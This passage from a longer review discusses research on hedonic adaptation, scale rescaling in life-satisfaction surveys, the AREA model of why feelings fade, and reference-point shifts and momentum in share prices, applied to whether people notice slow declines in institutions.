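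The figure for disability is probably small because it includes many mild cases. Among people officially certified as 100% disabled, satisfaction was 1.20 standard deviations below its earlier level. Divorce also had a lasting effect.

The best evidence on large lottery wins comes from Sweden. In 2020 Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported on people who had played the lottery 5 to 22 years earlier. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference did not shrink with time. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

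Based on the panel results, Diener and colleagues proposed five revisions to the treadmill theory. Several concern the set point, the level of happiness to which a person tends to return.

- Most people's set point is positive, not neutral. In one large international survey, 80% of respondents called themselves very or quite happy.
- Set points differ between people, partly because of inborn temperament.
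- A person has several set points, because pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move in different directions.
- Set points can change. Over 17 years of the German panel, 24% of people ended at a significantly different level from where they began, and 9% moved by about two standard deviations or more.
- People differ in how far they adapt to the same event. Some were still happier years after marrying, but others were lastingly less happy, so the average hid both.

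Later work has mostly confirmed that adaptation is neither automatic nor complete, but it has changed some details. In 2006, the evidence suggested that unemployment kept people's satisfaction lower even after they found new work. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* reports that studies with better controls did not confirm this. Satisfaction stays low during unemployment, with lost income explaining much of the drop, and largely recovers when people find a new job. This recovery is not adaptation, because it comes from a change in their circumstances.

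*Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?* (Kohler and Vanhoutte, 2025) found a similar pattern among more than 3,500 older Europeans who began to have trouble with everyday tasks such as dressing. At first, their life satisfaction fell by 0.11 standard deviations and a broader measure of their quality of life fell by 0.23. Well-being returned to its earlier level in people who regained their abilities, but it fell further in those whose disability persisted, and they adapted much less.

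Whether people seem to adapt also depends on what researchers ask them. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* describes a field experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay that gave very poor families prefabricated houses to replace shacks of cardboard and tin. Their satisfaction with their quality of life rose at first, but the gain had vanished within about 28 months. Their satisfaction with their housing stayed higher. They still noticed that the house was better, but it no longer affected how they rated their lives overall.

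When most people rate their lives as a whole, they probably think even less about courts and public agencies than about housing. A country's life satisfaction could therefore stay flat while its courts got worse, even if every citizen would rate the courts lower when asked about them directly.

### A change in feeling or a change in grading

A flat line may also mean that people have started rating their lives more strictly. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, yet Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. Researchers have since reported this Easterlin paradox in many other countries, though some economists dispute it. Easterlin's own explanation is a treadmill, in which people want more as they get more. The rival explanation, rescaling, is that people do feel better, but a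 7 now stands for a better life than it once did.

S. S. Stevens had made much the same objection to Helson's experiments with weights, when he said that the word had changed and not the sensation. Prati and Senik write the two explanations as formulas. With *s* for the standard a person applies, they are:

treadmill: *LS*(*t*) = *f*[ *h*( *c*(*t*), *s*(*t*) ) ]

rescaling: *LS*(*t*) = *f*[ *h*( *c*(*t*) ), *s*(*t*) ]

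*LS* is the satisfaction a person reports in year *t*, *c* is their circumstances, *h* is the feeling those circumstances produce, and *f* turns that feeling into a number on the scale. In the treadmill formula, the standard is inside *h*, so lowering it makes people feel better. In the rescaling formula, the standard is outside *h*, so lowering it raises the number people report without changing how they feel.

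The difference between the treadmill and rescaling readings matters a great deal in a decline. Suppose living conditions in a town fall from 60 points to 50 over ten years, residents' standards fall from 55 to 45, and residents report the gap between conditions and standards. They report 5 at the start and at the end. On the treadmill reading they feel as good as before, while on the rescaling reading they feel worse but rate their feelings more leniently.

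Asking residents about the past does not show which explanation is right. Those who apply today's standard of 45 to the old conditions will say that life used to be a 15. If rescaling is the explanation, they correctly remember having felt better and express it on today's scale. Easterlin argues instead that people asked about past happiness recall their circumstances, not their feelings, and work out how happy those circumstances would make them now. Both explanations predict the same three numbers (5, 5 and 15). Prati and Senik accept that no study has definitively separated the two, and think both processes may occur.

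Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, illustrates rescaling with Tongans who entered a visa lottery to move to New Zealand. Two to five years later, researchers asked winners and losers where they stood on a ten-step ladder from poorest to rich. The migrants' incomes had risen a good deal, yet they placed themselves no higher than the losers did. When the migrants rated their old life in Tonga, they put it 0.75 steps below their present one. Because income can be measured, researchers know in this case that the migrants' circumstances had improved and that they were judging their place on the ladder by a different standard.

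### Correcting the scale from memory

Prati and Senik assume that the rescaling interpretation is correct and work out what it would imply about the history of happiness. They use American surveys from 1959 to 2008 that asked people to place their current life, and their life five years earlier, on a ladder from the worst to the best possible life.

In 1959 the average answer was 6.58. In 1964 it was 6.81, and people then put their position five years earlier at 5.92, well below what Americans had actually said in 1959. Prati and Senik attribute most of that gap to a shift in the scale. Some of it is faulty memory, which they estimated by asking 1,647 Americans to rate their lives and then, two weeks later, to recall how satisfied they had been. The recalled ratings were 0.12 points too low on average. If the whole scale has moved up or down, the 1964 rating in terms of the 1959 scale is

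6.81 + (6.58 − 5.92 − 0.12) = 7.35

The reported improvement of 0.23 points becomes 0.77. Prati and Senik repeat this calculation for each five-year period and add up the shifts. By this method, satisfaction roughly doubled between 1959 and 2008. If they assume instead that the bottom of the scale stayed in place while the top rose, satisfaction grew about two and a half times, and the average American in 2008 would score 17.2 on the 1959 scale, which ended at 10.

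Their results from Ukraine are more relevant to a society in decline. Ukrainians rated their lives about the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But those questioned in 2023 remembered 2018 as far better than people had rated it at the time. After correction for this difference, satisfaction had fallen by almost two steps on the ladder. In Germany, people rated 2020, the first year of the pandemic, above the years before it, but in 2022 they remembered it as worse.

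The Ukrainian respondents' score was unchanged, but they clearly noticed the decline, since they also said that their lives had become much worse. Their feelings may have recovered, or only their grading may have changed, so the unchanged score does not by itself show that people can get used to war.

The main weakness of the correction is that Prati and Senik assume the average error in memory is the same after five years as after two weeks. They tested something close to this by asking 557 British people to recall their income from one and two years earlier, and found that the average error was about the same for both. But people have payslips to remind them of their income and nothing comparable for their happiness. Many also believe that life generally improves, and may infer that they were less happy before.

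A rough calculation from the published American averages suggests that the correction adds about three-quarters of a point every five years, before any allowance for errors of memory. If people's remembered ratings were too low by that much, no correction would be needed. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6 points and still found a smaller rise. They also cite a two-week study in which the error was about 0.13 in Western countries but 0.44 or slightly more in South Africa, so it evidently varies between populations.

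In Ukraine, the usual error would have made the past look worse than it was, so it cannot explain why people remembered the past as better, though nostalgia for peacetime could be the reason. The two surveys also questioned different people, and millions of Ukrainians had left the country between them.

Prati and Senik offer some evidence that their corrected measure is sound. In their British panel, a set of life events such as finding a job or paying off a debt explained 2.8% of the variation in how reported satisfaction changed over a year, but 10 to 11% of the variation in the corrected measure. Rescaling could explain this gap, but so could other differences between the measures. The ordinary measure is the difference between two answers given a year apart, perhaps in different moods, while the corrected one depends mainly on how people compare the two years in a single interview. In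 that interview, people also listed what had happened to them, and someone who has just mentioned a promotion may infer that life has improved.

Fabian tried another way to meet the memory objection. He designed two surveys, of 278 and 1,050 people, so that forgetting would not convincingly explain the results. Many respondents still gave the same score in successive years while saying their lives were getting better.

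Because the correction relies on memory, it can reveal an unnoticed decline only if people remember that things used to be better. If they have forgotten, or never knew, their recalled ratings fall along with their present ones, and the corrected line is as flat as the original.

### Using life events as a ruler

In *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, Harrison (2025) looked for rescaling without relying on memory. If people's idea of the best possible life improves while their idea of the worst stays the same, each point on the scale covers a larger range of feeling. An event that hurts as much as before will then lower the reported score by fewer points.

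Harrison used about 650,000 answers from the German panel, given from 1991 to 2022, to track how much five events affected reported satisfaction. On average, the effect shrank by about 35% over that period. If the events still affected people's feelings as much as before, each point on the scale would now equal about 1 / 0.65, or 1.5, of the old points, and the recent average of 7.4 would be about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s.

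The effect of losing a job roughly halved, from −0.6 to −0.3 points, and the effect of moving in with a partner also clearly shrank. There was weaker evidence that the effect of a new relationship shrank. The effects of separation and the death of a partner showed no clear change, although a stretched scale should shrink every effect equally. Harrison replies that the estimates for those two events are imprecise. For the death of a partner in 2020 to 2022, the estimate is compatible with anything from a 47% decrease to a 72% increase.

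Losing a job or moving in with someone may actually affect people less than it did in the 1990s. Harrison allowed for age, the regional unemployment rate and how common each event was, and the average effect still shrank. But it also shrank after adjustment for income, which fits poorly with the usual version of the theory, in which rising prosperity stretches the scale. Harrison considers rescaling the most plausible explanation but leaves the cause open. The method also cannot detect a scale that moves up or down as a whole, because such a shift does not change the measured effect of an event. If the scale had shifted down by about four points, Germans would be no happier than before.

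Harrison reaches similar conclusions to Prati and Senik by a different method, but each method assumes that a quantity nobody can observe stays constant. Prati and Senik assume this about the average error of memory, and Harrison about the true pain or pleasure of a life event. Their agreement makes some rescaling more likely, but it does not show how much of any particular flat line is due to rescaling.

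### Crime, corruption and war

Most of this research concerns private events, but the economist Carol Graham has asked whether people also adapt to lasting social conditions. In *Adaptation amidst Prosperity and Adversity* (2011), she suggests that adaptation could help explain why some societies remain stuck with high levels of poverty and corruption while most of their citizens report being fairly happy. Adaptation protects people from misery, but it may also weaken the pressure for reform.

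According to *Hardship and Happiness*, Afghan victims of crime or corruption generally did not report being unhappy about it, most likely because both had become normal. In some regions under Taliban influence, where crime and corruption were less common, people who had encountered corruption did report being unhappier. The average Afghan was happier than the world average, but rated their life much lower when asked to compare it with the best possible life.

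These findings fit adaptation, but they compare different people in different places at one time. The gap between victims and others could also be smaller because the others are worse off. Suppose that in an honest district, people who have never had to pay a bribe rate their happiness at 7 on average, and those who have rate it at 6. In a corrupt district, where everyone expects to pay sooner or later, both groups rate it at 5. Paying a bribe makes no difference there, but both groups are less happy than their counterparts in the honest district. Victims in a corrupt place may also blame themselves less or feel less singled out, which would reduce the effect on each victim without making anyone indifferent to the system.

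People can react less to bad institutions without lowering their standard for them. The Afghans in these surveys put up with crime and corruption, but they had little trust in public institutions and still wanted political freedom. They seem to have known that their institutions were bad, though each new encounter with crime or corruption may have distressed them less.

Predictability may matter as well as frequency. Graham, Chattopadhyay and Picon (2010), in *Adapting to Adversity*, cite evidence that people adapt better to unpleasant certainty than to uncertainty. An official who always demands the same bribe may therefore become easier to live with than an unpredictable one, even if the first takes more money over the year.

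Greyling and Rossouw (2024), in *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*, describe a study by the economist Heinz Welsch of civil war and happiness across 44 countries. A rise in the number of victims lowered average happiness, but the number itself did not, which Welsch took as a sign of partial adaptation. If that holds generally, a slow decline should cause little unhappiness at any one time, as Hsee and Abelson's velocity relation also implies.

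Greyling and Rossouw measured the mood of tweets in ten countries around the first pandemic lockdowns and the invasion of Ukraine. Mood fell after both and recovered within two to three weeks. None of the ten countries was at war, so it is not surprising that people there went back to tweeting about other topics. Lockdowns did take away people's freedom, but the mood of tweets depends heavily on what is new, and the Germans who later remembered 2020 as a bad year had not simply got used to the lockdowns by the spring.

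Comparisons between countries suggest that adaptation to bad government is far from complete. Diener and colleagues report that a country's wealth and its respect for human rights both strongly predict how happy its people are. If people adapted fully, only recent changes in these conditions would matter, and a population repressed for decades would be as happy as any other. But rich countries also tend to respect rights more, so these correlations cannot isolate the effect of government.

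### Sudden events and slow ones

Nearly all the panel studies follow events with a known date, because researchers need to know when the "before" period ends. A widow knows what she lost and when, but if a local court gets slightly slower every year, the people who use it may never be able to say when the loss began. The studies show how feelings change after people notice a loss, but a slow decline may produce no feeling in the first place.

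If people do notice each small loss, the panel results imply that their distress during a long decline depends greatly on how fast the feeling fades. Suppose that each year's decline adds one unit of distress, and that a quarter of all accumulated distress fades each year. The total then levels off at four units, however long the decline lasts. The same arithmetic applies to a standard of judgment that moves a quarter of the way toward current conditions each year. A sudden loss equal to thirty years of decline would cause thirty units at once. But if the feeling hardly fades, as with unemployment and lasting disability, thirty years of slow decline ends up causing almost as much distress as the sudden loss. No panel has measured how fast distress fades after losses of freedom or of honest government.

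In the existing data, old age comes closest to a slow decline. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* criticises the best-known disability study because many of its participants were elderly people whose health was already deteriorating, so the fact that their satisfaction did not recover is weak evidence of how a younger person would adjust. Their answers are useful here because their health was probably getting worse gradually, and their satisfaction did not return to normal as it would have if they had kept getting used to each new loss. However, people feel pain and weakness directly, unlike a court's loss of independence.

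Panel studies could also test whether people get used to slow institutional decline, because public services do not worsen everywhere at the same rate. Researchers could match respondents' yearly answers to local records of court delays or hospital waiting times. They would need to ask respondents how good the service is now, how good it was five years ago and how much its condition bothers them. They could then check those memories against the records, which they cannot do with memories of happiness.

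## Laboratory experiments on why feelings fade

Panel studies show that people soon get used to some lasting changes, such as marriage, but not others, such as unemployment. These studies do not show why feelings fade. Wilson and Gilbert (2008) propose in *Explaining Away* that a feeling fades once people have made sense of the event that caused it. Most of their own evidence comes from short experiments that gave students a pleasant surprise and varied whether they could work out what it meant.

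### Attend, react, explain, adapt

Wilson and Gilbert call their account the AREA model, after its four steps: attend, react, explain and adapt. If an event doesn't matter to people, or they already understand it well enough, they pay it little attention and feel little. If it matters and they don't understand it, they attend to it, react strongly and try to explain it. They keep returning to it until they succeed, and then they think about it less often and feel less when they do.

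Suppose a student fails a test. If he never studied, or if the course lets him drop his lowest grade, he will soon forget about it. If he studied hard, expected to do well and needs the course to graduate, he will go over the failure again and again.

In the model, people have explained an event when they know what it is, why it happened, how it fits their view of themselves and what follows from it. The student who discovers that he misread half the questions knows the cause, but he may still not know whether he can graduate or whether he is as able as he thought. If two students both attribute an A in algebra to talent, the one who has always done well will adapt faster than the one who has never succeeded at mathematics before, because the second has to revise her idea of herself.

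Earlier research offered three principles about why feelings fade. Strong feelings set off processes that oppose them, as when the body calms itself or a jilted man turns on the television. Events shift the reference point people use to judge later events, as in Helson's theory. Events also affect people more while people are paying attention to them. Wilson and Gilbert add explaining an event to the list of opposing processes, and they describe what draws attention to an event and what lets that attention fade.

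Wilson and Gilbert leave reference points out of their AREA model because they doubt that people routinely compare the present with the past. When a court weakens, Helson's theory implies that citizens stop minding because their standard has dropped, so they should also rate the court more highly than before. In the AREA model, they can still rate it as poor but feel very little, because they have long since understood how it got that way.

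### A dollar from the Smile Society

In *The pleasures of uncertainty*, Wilson, Centerbar and colleagues (2005) tested the model's central idea by giving away money. Students in a library received a card with a dollar coin attached. The text on the card named the giver as "The Smile Society" and mentioned that it liked random acts of kindness. On some cards, the questions "Who are we?" and "Why do we do this?" introduced the same lines. The questions added no information, but they made the text seem like an explanation. Five minutes later, a second experimenter surveyed the students, and those whose cards included the questions reported a less positive mood than the others.

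Because the experimenters measured mood only once, the two groups may already have differed when they first read the card. In another experiment, they measured mood more than once. Participants watched an uplifting film about Rudy, a real man who fulfils his dream of playing football for his university, and then read two equally happy accounts of his later life. Some learned which account was true. Both groups were in a good mood right after reading. Five minutes later, those who still didn't know which account was true were in a better mood than those who did, and they reported thinking about the accounts more.

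People don't seem to expect this. Wilson and colleagues described the situations to other people, who overwhelmingly preferred to have the explanation and tended to predict that it would make them happier.

Wilson and Gilbert describe a related 2007 study in which students chose their favourite gifts from a set that included chocolates and a disposable camera. Those who knew they would get one of their two favourites, but not which, stayed in a good mood longer than those who knew they would get both. *Incidental Emotions and Hedonic Forecasting* similarly reports that people enjoyed a series of sweets for longer if they knew that one might taste bad.

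### Uncertain admirers

In *He Loves Me, He Loves Me Not* (2010), Whitchurch, Wilson and Gilbert told 47 women at the University of Virginia that male students elsewhere had looked at their Facebook profiles and rated how well they would get on. Each woman then saw the profiles of four of these men, who were all fictitious.

| What the women heard about the four men | Attraction to them (standard scores) | Thoughts about them (1 to 9) | Mood, first rating (1 to 21) | Mood, second rating |
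|---|---|---|---|---|
| They liked you best | 0.12 | 3.6 | 16.1 | 15.2 |
| They liked you about average | −0.62 | 4.6 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| Either of these | 0.57 | 5.1 | 16.6 | 16.9 |

The uncertain women were the most attracted to the men, significantly more so than the women who were sure the men liked them best (*p* = 0.04).

Mood is a better test of the AREA model than attraction, because attraction is not the same as a lasting feeling. Between the two ratings, the mood of the women with certain good news slipped and the mood of the uncertain women rose slightly. The model predicts this, but the difference was not statistically significant, and each group had only about 16 women. One result about thoughts doesn't quite fit the model. Women who heard that the men liked them about average had nothing left to work out, yet they reported thinking about the men more than women with good news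 did. That difference may be due to chance.

### Puzzled by a film

Withholding a fact leaves people with less information and also gives them a feeling of not knowing. Bar-Anan, Wilson and Gilbert (2009), in *The Feeling of Uncertainty Intensifies Affective Reactions*, separated these two effects. Students watched a five-minute film clip and, at set moments, read aloud phrases such as "I see what's happening" or "I'm not sure what's happening". They believed the study was about multitasking. Everyone who watched a given clip had the same information.

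In the first three studies, students who voiced uncertainty reacted more strongly to scenes from sports films (*p* = 0.03 and 0.01). The same effect for a documentary about homeless people in New York was borderline in one study (*p* = 0.05) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.15), but it was significant when Bar-Anan and colleagues combined the two. In a fourth study, 29 students each watched two pleasant clips, one with each kind of phrase. They rated their feelings at 7.0 out of 9 after the uncertain phrases and 6.4 after the certain ones.

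These results fit the idea that understanding weakens feeling, but not the AREA model's explanation, in which people feel more because they attend more. Bar-Anan and colleagues found no significant effect on any of seven questions about attention, or on memory for the clips. In the fourth study, curiosity accounted for the whole effect. Other evidence does suggest that attention plays a part. In an experiment that Wilson and Gilbert describe, people took a test that was 70% reliable and learned that they probably had a rare, useful (and fictitious) hormone. They later remembered less of a recorded book than people who were sure they had the hormone, as though they were still thinking about the result.

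The film studies also measured how strong a feeling was, not how quickly it faded. The students in the fourth study rated the clips again after seven minutes of other work, and the gap between the two kinds of phrase had not changed significantly.

### How far the results can be trusted

No direct replication of the gift-card, Facebook or film-clip experiments appears to have been published. All three come from the same circle of researchers, and several of the key results only just reach statistical significance.

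Tests of related claims have not clearly supported them. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* reports that a large multi-laboratory project tested whether people favour emotionally attractive options more when the outcome is uncertain, and found a very small effect in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Less is more* lists a mixed result for the claim that people like others more when they know less about them. Neither claim is about feelings fading, so these results are only a reason for caution.

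Experiments that Wilco van Dijk and Marcel Zeelenberg published in 2006 pose a more direct challenge. *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* (Anderson, Carleton and colleagues, 2019) describes how participants imagined winning a CD, a dinner for two, or one of these without knowing which. Those who didn't know felt less pleased than the others. In a second experiment, participants imagined losing a winning lottery ticket, and those who didn't know which prize they had lost felt less bad. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these results may differ from those of the gift study because the prizes were imaginary, whereas students in the gift study took theirs home. They also note that none of these studies measured how uncertain people felt, so a little uncertainty might strengthen feelings and a lot might weaken them.

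### Unpleasant events

Most of the experiments designed to test the model concern pleasant events, because its prediction about them was new. For unpleasant events, Wilson and Gilbert rely mainly on other people's research.

Their most striking example is a 1992 study of people with a parent who had Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness. A year after taking a genetic test, participants who got good news and those who got bad news had both returned to their earlier level of well-being. Those with an inconclusive result were worse off than either group. But people who know they will probably fall ill can also make plans, so understanding the news may not be what helped.

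An experiment by Ethan Kross, Ozlem Ayduk and Walter Mischel (2005) comes closer to isolating the effect of explaining a feeling. People recalled an encounter that had made them angry, either reliving it or viewing it from a distance, and wrote about either what they felt or why. Only those who viewed it from a distance and wrote about why were noticeably less upset.

Noise is a harder case for the model. Neil Weinstein interviewed people four months and sixteen months after a noisy highway opened near their homes, and found them slightly more annoyed the second time. Wilson and Gilbert reply that traffic noise is hard to explain because it is varied and unpredictable. Yet the residents surely knew what the noise was, where it came from and what it meant for them. If something must also be predictable to count as explained, the model can fit almost any result. Wilson and Gilbert concede that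 they cannot measure explanation directly and that their definition may be too broad.

### Two predictions for slow loss

Wilson and Gilbert do not discuss gradual decline, so what their model implies about it is a matter of inference.

This implies that if people never notice a loss, the process never starts and there is no reaction to fade. They must also find the loss important and puzzling, and small, regular losses are unlikely to seem either. If a typical court case takes two days longer each year, the extra delay matters little to anyone, and by the fifth year people already have an explanation for it because it looks just like the previous four increases. By this reasoning, a government that closes one courthouse every January should provoke less feeling than one that closes the same number at irregular intervals, for a different reason each time.

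The model also implies that when people do notice a step, a ready explanation should shorten their reaction, while a step that nobody can explain should stay on their minds. "This is progress" is a convenient explanation because it is simple and familiar and fits almost any change, from the closure of a bank branch to the replacement of a caseworker by an AI system. It explains hardly anything, but the questions on the gift card also explained hardly anything and still made the feeling fade sooner. If the same AI system began to refuse claims that it used to grant, and nobody could say why, the model predicts that applicants would stay upset for longer.

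Van Dijk and Zeelenberg's lottery result suggests the opposite. If it holds for real losses, people who sense that they have lost some control may mind less because they cannot say what they have lost.

When a critic, such as a journalist, shows exactly why the courts are failing, readers understand the decline, which in the AREA model should help them stop thinking about it. But the content of the explanation also matters. Wilson and Gilbert accept that people feel worse for longer when they blame a failure on their own stupidity than when they blame a hard test. An explanation that blames someone who is still in office could likewise keep readers angry.

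Researchers could test both predictions with an online budgeting service that people use daily for six weeks. Users would start with twenty decisions to make. One group would lose ten of them on a single day, and another would lose ten one at a time. The researchers would announce the changes to a random half of each group, so that noticing did not depend only on how observant a person was. A third group would lose none, which would show how often people report changes that never happened. Users would rate their annoyance every day along with several other things, since a question about annoyance alone might make them look for a cause. If the first prediction is right, small unannounced steps should cause hardly any annoyance on any day, rather than annoyance that wears off.

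To test the second prediction, the researchers would vary the announcements. One version would give no reason, another would call the change an improvement, and a third would admit that it makes the company more money. Under the model, annoyance should last longest among users who get no reason. The admission would help to separate understanding from reassurance. If it also shortened the annoyance, understanding would be the likely cause. If only the claim of improvement did so, users may instead have persuaded themselves that the restriction was good for them.

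## Trading experiments and market records: slow news and moving reference points

Unlike a student who misses a slow colour change in a laboratory film, an investor who misses a company's slow decline loses money. Because share prices are numbers, researchers can more easily measure how far a person's standard has moved. Some have asked people what price would now please or disappoint them. Others have searched decades of market records for signs that investors react late to news that arrives in small pieces.

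### How far a reference point moves

Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2006), in *Reference Point Adaptation*, asked 138 American students to imagine buying a share for $30 and learning a month later that it had risen to $36. The students then said what price this month would make them just as happy as that news had. If their reference point were still $30, they would answer $36. If it had moved all the way to $36, they would want another $6 and answer $42. The average answer was $40.24.

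Let *V* turn a gain or loss into pleasure or pain, *R*₀ and *R*₁ be the old and new reference points, *P*₁ last month's price and *P*₂ the price a student names. Equal happiness then means

*V*(*P*₂ − *R*₁) = *V*(*P*₁ − *R*₀), so *R*₁ − *R*₀ = *P*₂ − *P*₁

The reference point had therefore risen by $4.24, or 71% of the gain. Another 141 students imagined a fall from $30 to $24 and named the price that would make them just as sad again. Their average answer was $21.49, so their reference point had fallen by only $2.51, or 42% of the loss.

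Arkes and colleagues attribute the difference to people's wish to feel good. Raising the reference point after a gain lets people treat that gain as settled and enjoy the next one separately, but lowering it after a loss means accepting the loss as final and being hurt again by the next one. When students in a variant of the experiment imagined selling the share at the new price and buying it back, which settles the first gain or loss, their reference points moved further after both gains and losses.

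A hundred students also traded for real money. Each held a share "bought" for $20 that had since risen to $26 or fallen to $14, and a coin toss would soon move it another $4 up or down. Before the toss, the student stated the lowest price they would accept for it. The experimenters then drew a price at random and bought the share if the draw was at least that high, so students did best by stating what the share was really worth to them. At that price *P*, selling is as good as waiting for the high price *H* or the low price *L*:

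*V*(*P* − *R*₁) = ½*V*(*H* − *R*₁) + ½*V*(*L* − *R*₁)

Arkes and colleagues assumed a formula for *V* from prospect theory and solved for *R*₁. They later used both methods with students in China, South Korea and the United States (*A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation*, 2008).

| Method | Students | Shift after a $6 gain | Shift after a $6 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, first study | American | $4.24 | $2.51 |
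| Questions, later study | American | $3.63 | $2.56 |
| Questions, later study | Chinese and Korean | $6.15 | $4.21 |
| Real money, first study | American | $5.75 | $5.13 |
| Real money, later study | American | $6.62 | $4.92 |
| Real money, later study | Chinese and Korean | $6.65 | $5.54 |

The pattern is consistent, but each method has a weakness. In the questionnaires, students may have thought in percentages. After a 20% rise from $30 to $36, another 20% rise is $7.20, while after a 20% fall from $30 to $24, another 20% fall is only $4.80. The reference point would then seem to move further after gains, even if it moved all the way to the new price in both cases. If happiness depends on the ratio of the price to the reference point, the first study's answers imply shifts of $3.53 after the gain and $3.14 after the loss. In the later study the asymmetry disappears, with shifts of $3.03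 and $3.20 for Americans and $5.13 and $5.26 for the Asian students.

The real-money results depend on the formula for *V*, and solving for the reference point can give two solutions. With the formula from the first study, a student who asks $15.23 for the fallen share may have a reference point still at $20 or one that has dropped to about $15.24, so the same answer could mean no adaptation or nearly complete adaptation. Arkes and colleagues did find the asymmetry with every set of parameters they tried in the later study, although at the extreme settings fewer than a tenth of the answers yielded a reference point.

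### The first price and the last

Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007), in *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, asked for the reference point almost directly. They told 55 students in Mannheim to imagine that they had bought a share just before a holiday and could watch its price but not trade. Each student saw graphs of 63 price histories and marked the selling price that would leave them neither happy nor unhappy.

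Many of the histories came in pairs that differed in only one respect. In one pair, the price went either from €250 to €200, €150 and back to €200, or from €150 to €200, €250 and back to €200. The final, highest, lowest and average prices were the same in both, but the average neutral price was €235 for the share bought at €250 and €182 for the one bought at €150. Across all the histories, the first price received about half the weight, the last about 30%, and the prices in between shared the remaining 20%. The highest price had little influence of its own, unlike the most intense moment in studies of remembered pain.

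Students' neutral price shifted more after a temporary rise than after a temporary fall. When the price stayed at €200 throughout, they put the neutral price at €202.22. A temporary rise to €250 raised that figure by €6.11, and a temporary fall to €150 lowered it by €4.15. This agrees with Arkes and colleagues and comes from a different team using a different method, though the gap between the two shifts is only about €2.

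The published version of the study, *Reference-Point Formation and Updating*, concludes that reference prices are "not recursive". In a recursive model, the new standard depends only on the previous standard and the latest price, so every old price loses influence as new ones arrive. The citizen whose standard moves a quarter of the way towards the present each year fits this kind of model, and stays within four points of courts that fall steadily from 100 to 70 over 30 years. With the Mannheim students' weights, the standard would be

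0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 85 = 88

This is 18 points above the courts, a gap that would be much harder to miss.

But the averages hide large differences between people. Of the Mannheim students, 16 relied mainly on the purchase price, 8 mainly on the current price and 30 on a mixture. Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, in *Reference Point Formation*, also found that people use different reference points in risky choices, most commonly the status quo. Someone who always judges from the status quo stops seeing a loss once it is part of the status quo. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) describe the evidence on how reference points form as scarce and mixed.

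### Should a decline be easier to see than an improvement?

If people's standards follow losses more slowly than gains, a decline should stay visible longer than an equal improvement. This contradicts the idea that people are especially blind to gradual loss. In the recursive model, when the actual level changes by one point a year, the gap between it and the standard eventually settles at 1/*a* points, where *a* is the share of the gap that the standard closes each year.

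| Source of the shares (first study) | Share closed after a loss | Share closed after a gain | Final gap in a decline | Final gap in an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judged in dollars | 42% | 71% | 2.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Questions, judged in percentages | 52% | 59% | 1.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Real-money trades | 86% | 96% | 1.2 points | 1.0 point |

A person who notices only gaps of two points or more would notice the decline but not the improvement in the first row, and neither in the other rows. These shares come from single price changes over an imagined week or month, so they don't measure how fast standards for courts move over a year. But they show that the advantage for losses could be anything from substantial to negligible.

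The advantage may also depend on having the old level on record. The questions reminded students that they had paid $30, and the graphs in Mannheim showed every price since the purchase, so participants didn't have to remember them. Few citizens could say how independent their courts were in 1995, and most never chose an institution at a known level, as buyers do when they pay a known price. Without a record, people have to reconstruct the old level from memory, and what they have seen since may distort that memory.

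Arkes and colleagues propose that investors resist lowering a reference point because doing so means admitting a loss. Someone who doesn't know that there has been a loss has nothing to admit, so this motive would not keep their standard from slipping. Researchers could test this by showing people the purchase price once and asking a month later, without a graph, what price would feel like neither a gain nor a loss. If the purchase price had lost most of its influence on their answers, the slow adjustment to losses would depend largely on having a record of that price.

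Seeing a loss clearly does not always make people act on it. Arkes and colleagues describe an investor who bought a share at $30 that is now worth $20 and is equally likely to rise or fall by $5. If her reference point is still $30, prospect theory predicts that she will keep the share, because people who feel they are losing tend to take risks to recover. If her reference point has dropped to $20, the theory predicts that she will sell. Investors do tend to hold losing shares too long and sell winning ones too soon, which economists call the disposition effect. A citizen who still measures the courts against their best years might prefer to wait for them to recover.

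### Gradual news in share prices

Shares that have done well over the past year tend to keep doing well for some months, while those that have done badly tend to lag. Economists call this momentum. One explanation is that investors react slowly to news. If they reacted fully at once, past returns would not help to predict later ones.

Da, Gurun and Warachka (2014), in *Frog in the Pan*, proposed that investors are particularly slow to absorb news that comes in small, frequent pieces. (They took the name from the legend, which healthy frogs do not bear out.) To test this, they needed to separate shares that had moved gradually from shares that had moved just as far in a few jumps. Their measure of information discreteness is

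ID = sign(past return) × (% negative days − % positive days)

The past return covers twelve months and leaves out the most recent one. Its sign is +1 for a share that has risen and −1 for one that has fallen. A low ID means the news was continuous, and a high ID means it was discrete.

Suppose two shares each lose 20% over 200 trading days. The first falls on 110 days (55%) and rises on 90 (45%), so its ID is −1 × (0.55 − 0.45) = −0.10. The second falls on 97 days (48.5%) and rises on 103 (51.5%), but a few of its falls are very large. Its ID is −1 × (0.485 − 0.515) = +0.03. These values match the averages for the most continuous and most discrete fifths of American shares, so "gradual" and "sudden" declines differ fairly subtly here.

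Da and colleagues sorted shares from 1927 to 2007 by past return, then by ID, and recorded how they did over six months.

| News during the past year | Return of past winners | Return of past losers | Momentum profit (winners minus losers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most discrete | 7.53% | 9.60% | −2.07% |
| Second fifth | 9.48% | 8.84% | 0.64% |
| Middle fifth | 10.01% | 6.89% | 3.12% |
| Fourth fifth | 9.98% | 5.62% | 4.36% |
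| Most continuous | 9.56% | 3.62% | 5.94% |

The momentum profit is 8.01 percentage points higher after continuous news than after discrete news. The losers account for about three-quarters of that gap, and for slightly more than half in the years since 1980. Investors thus seem to have underreacted to gradual bad news at least as much as to gradual good news. On average, the gradual losers later rose, but much less than shares that had crashed.

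The momentum profit after continuous news lasted eight months, compared with two after discrete news, and did not reverse over three years. If investors had overreacted to a trend, prices should eventually have reversed, so the lack of a reversal suggests that the original reaction was too weak.

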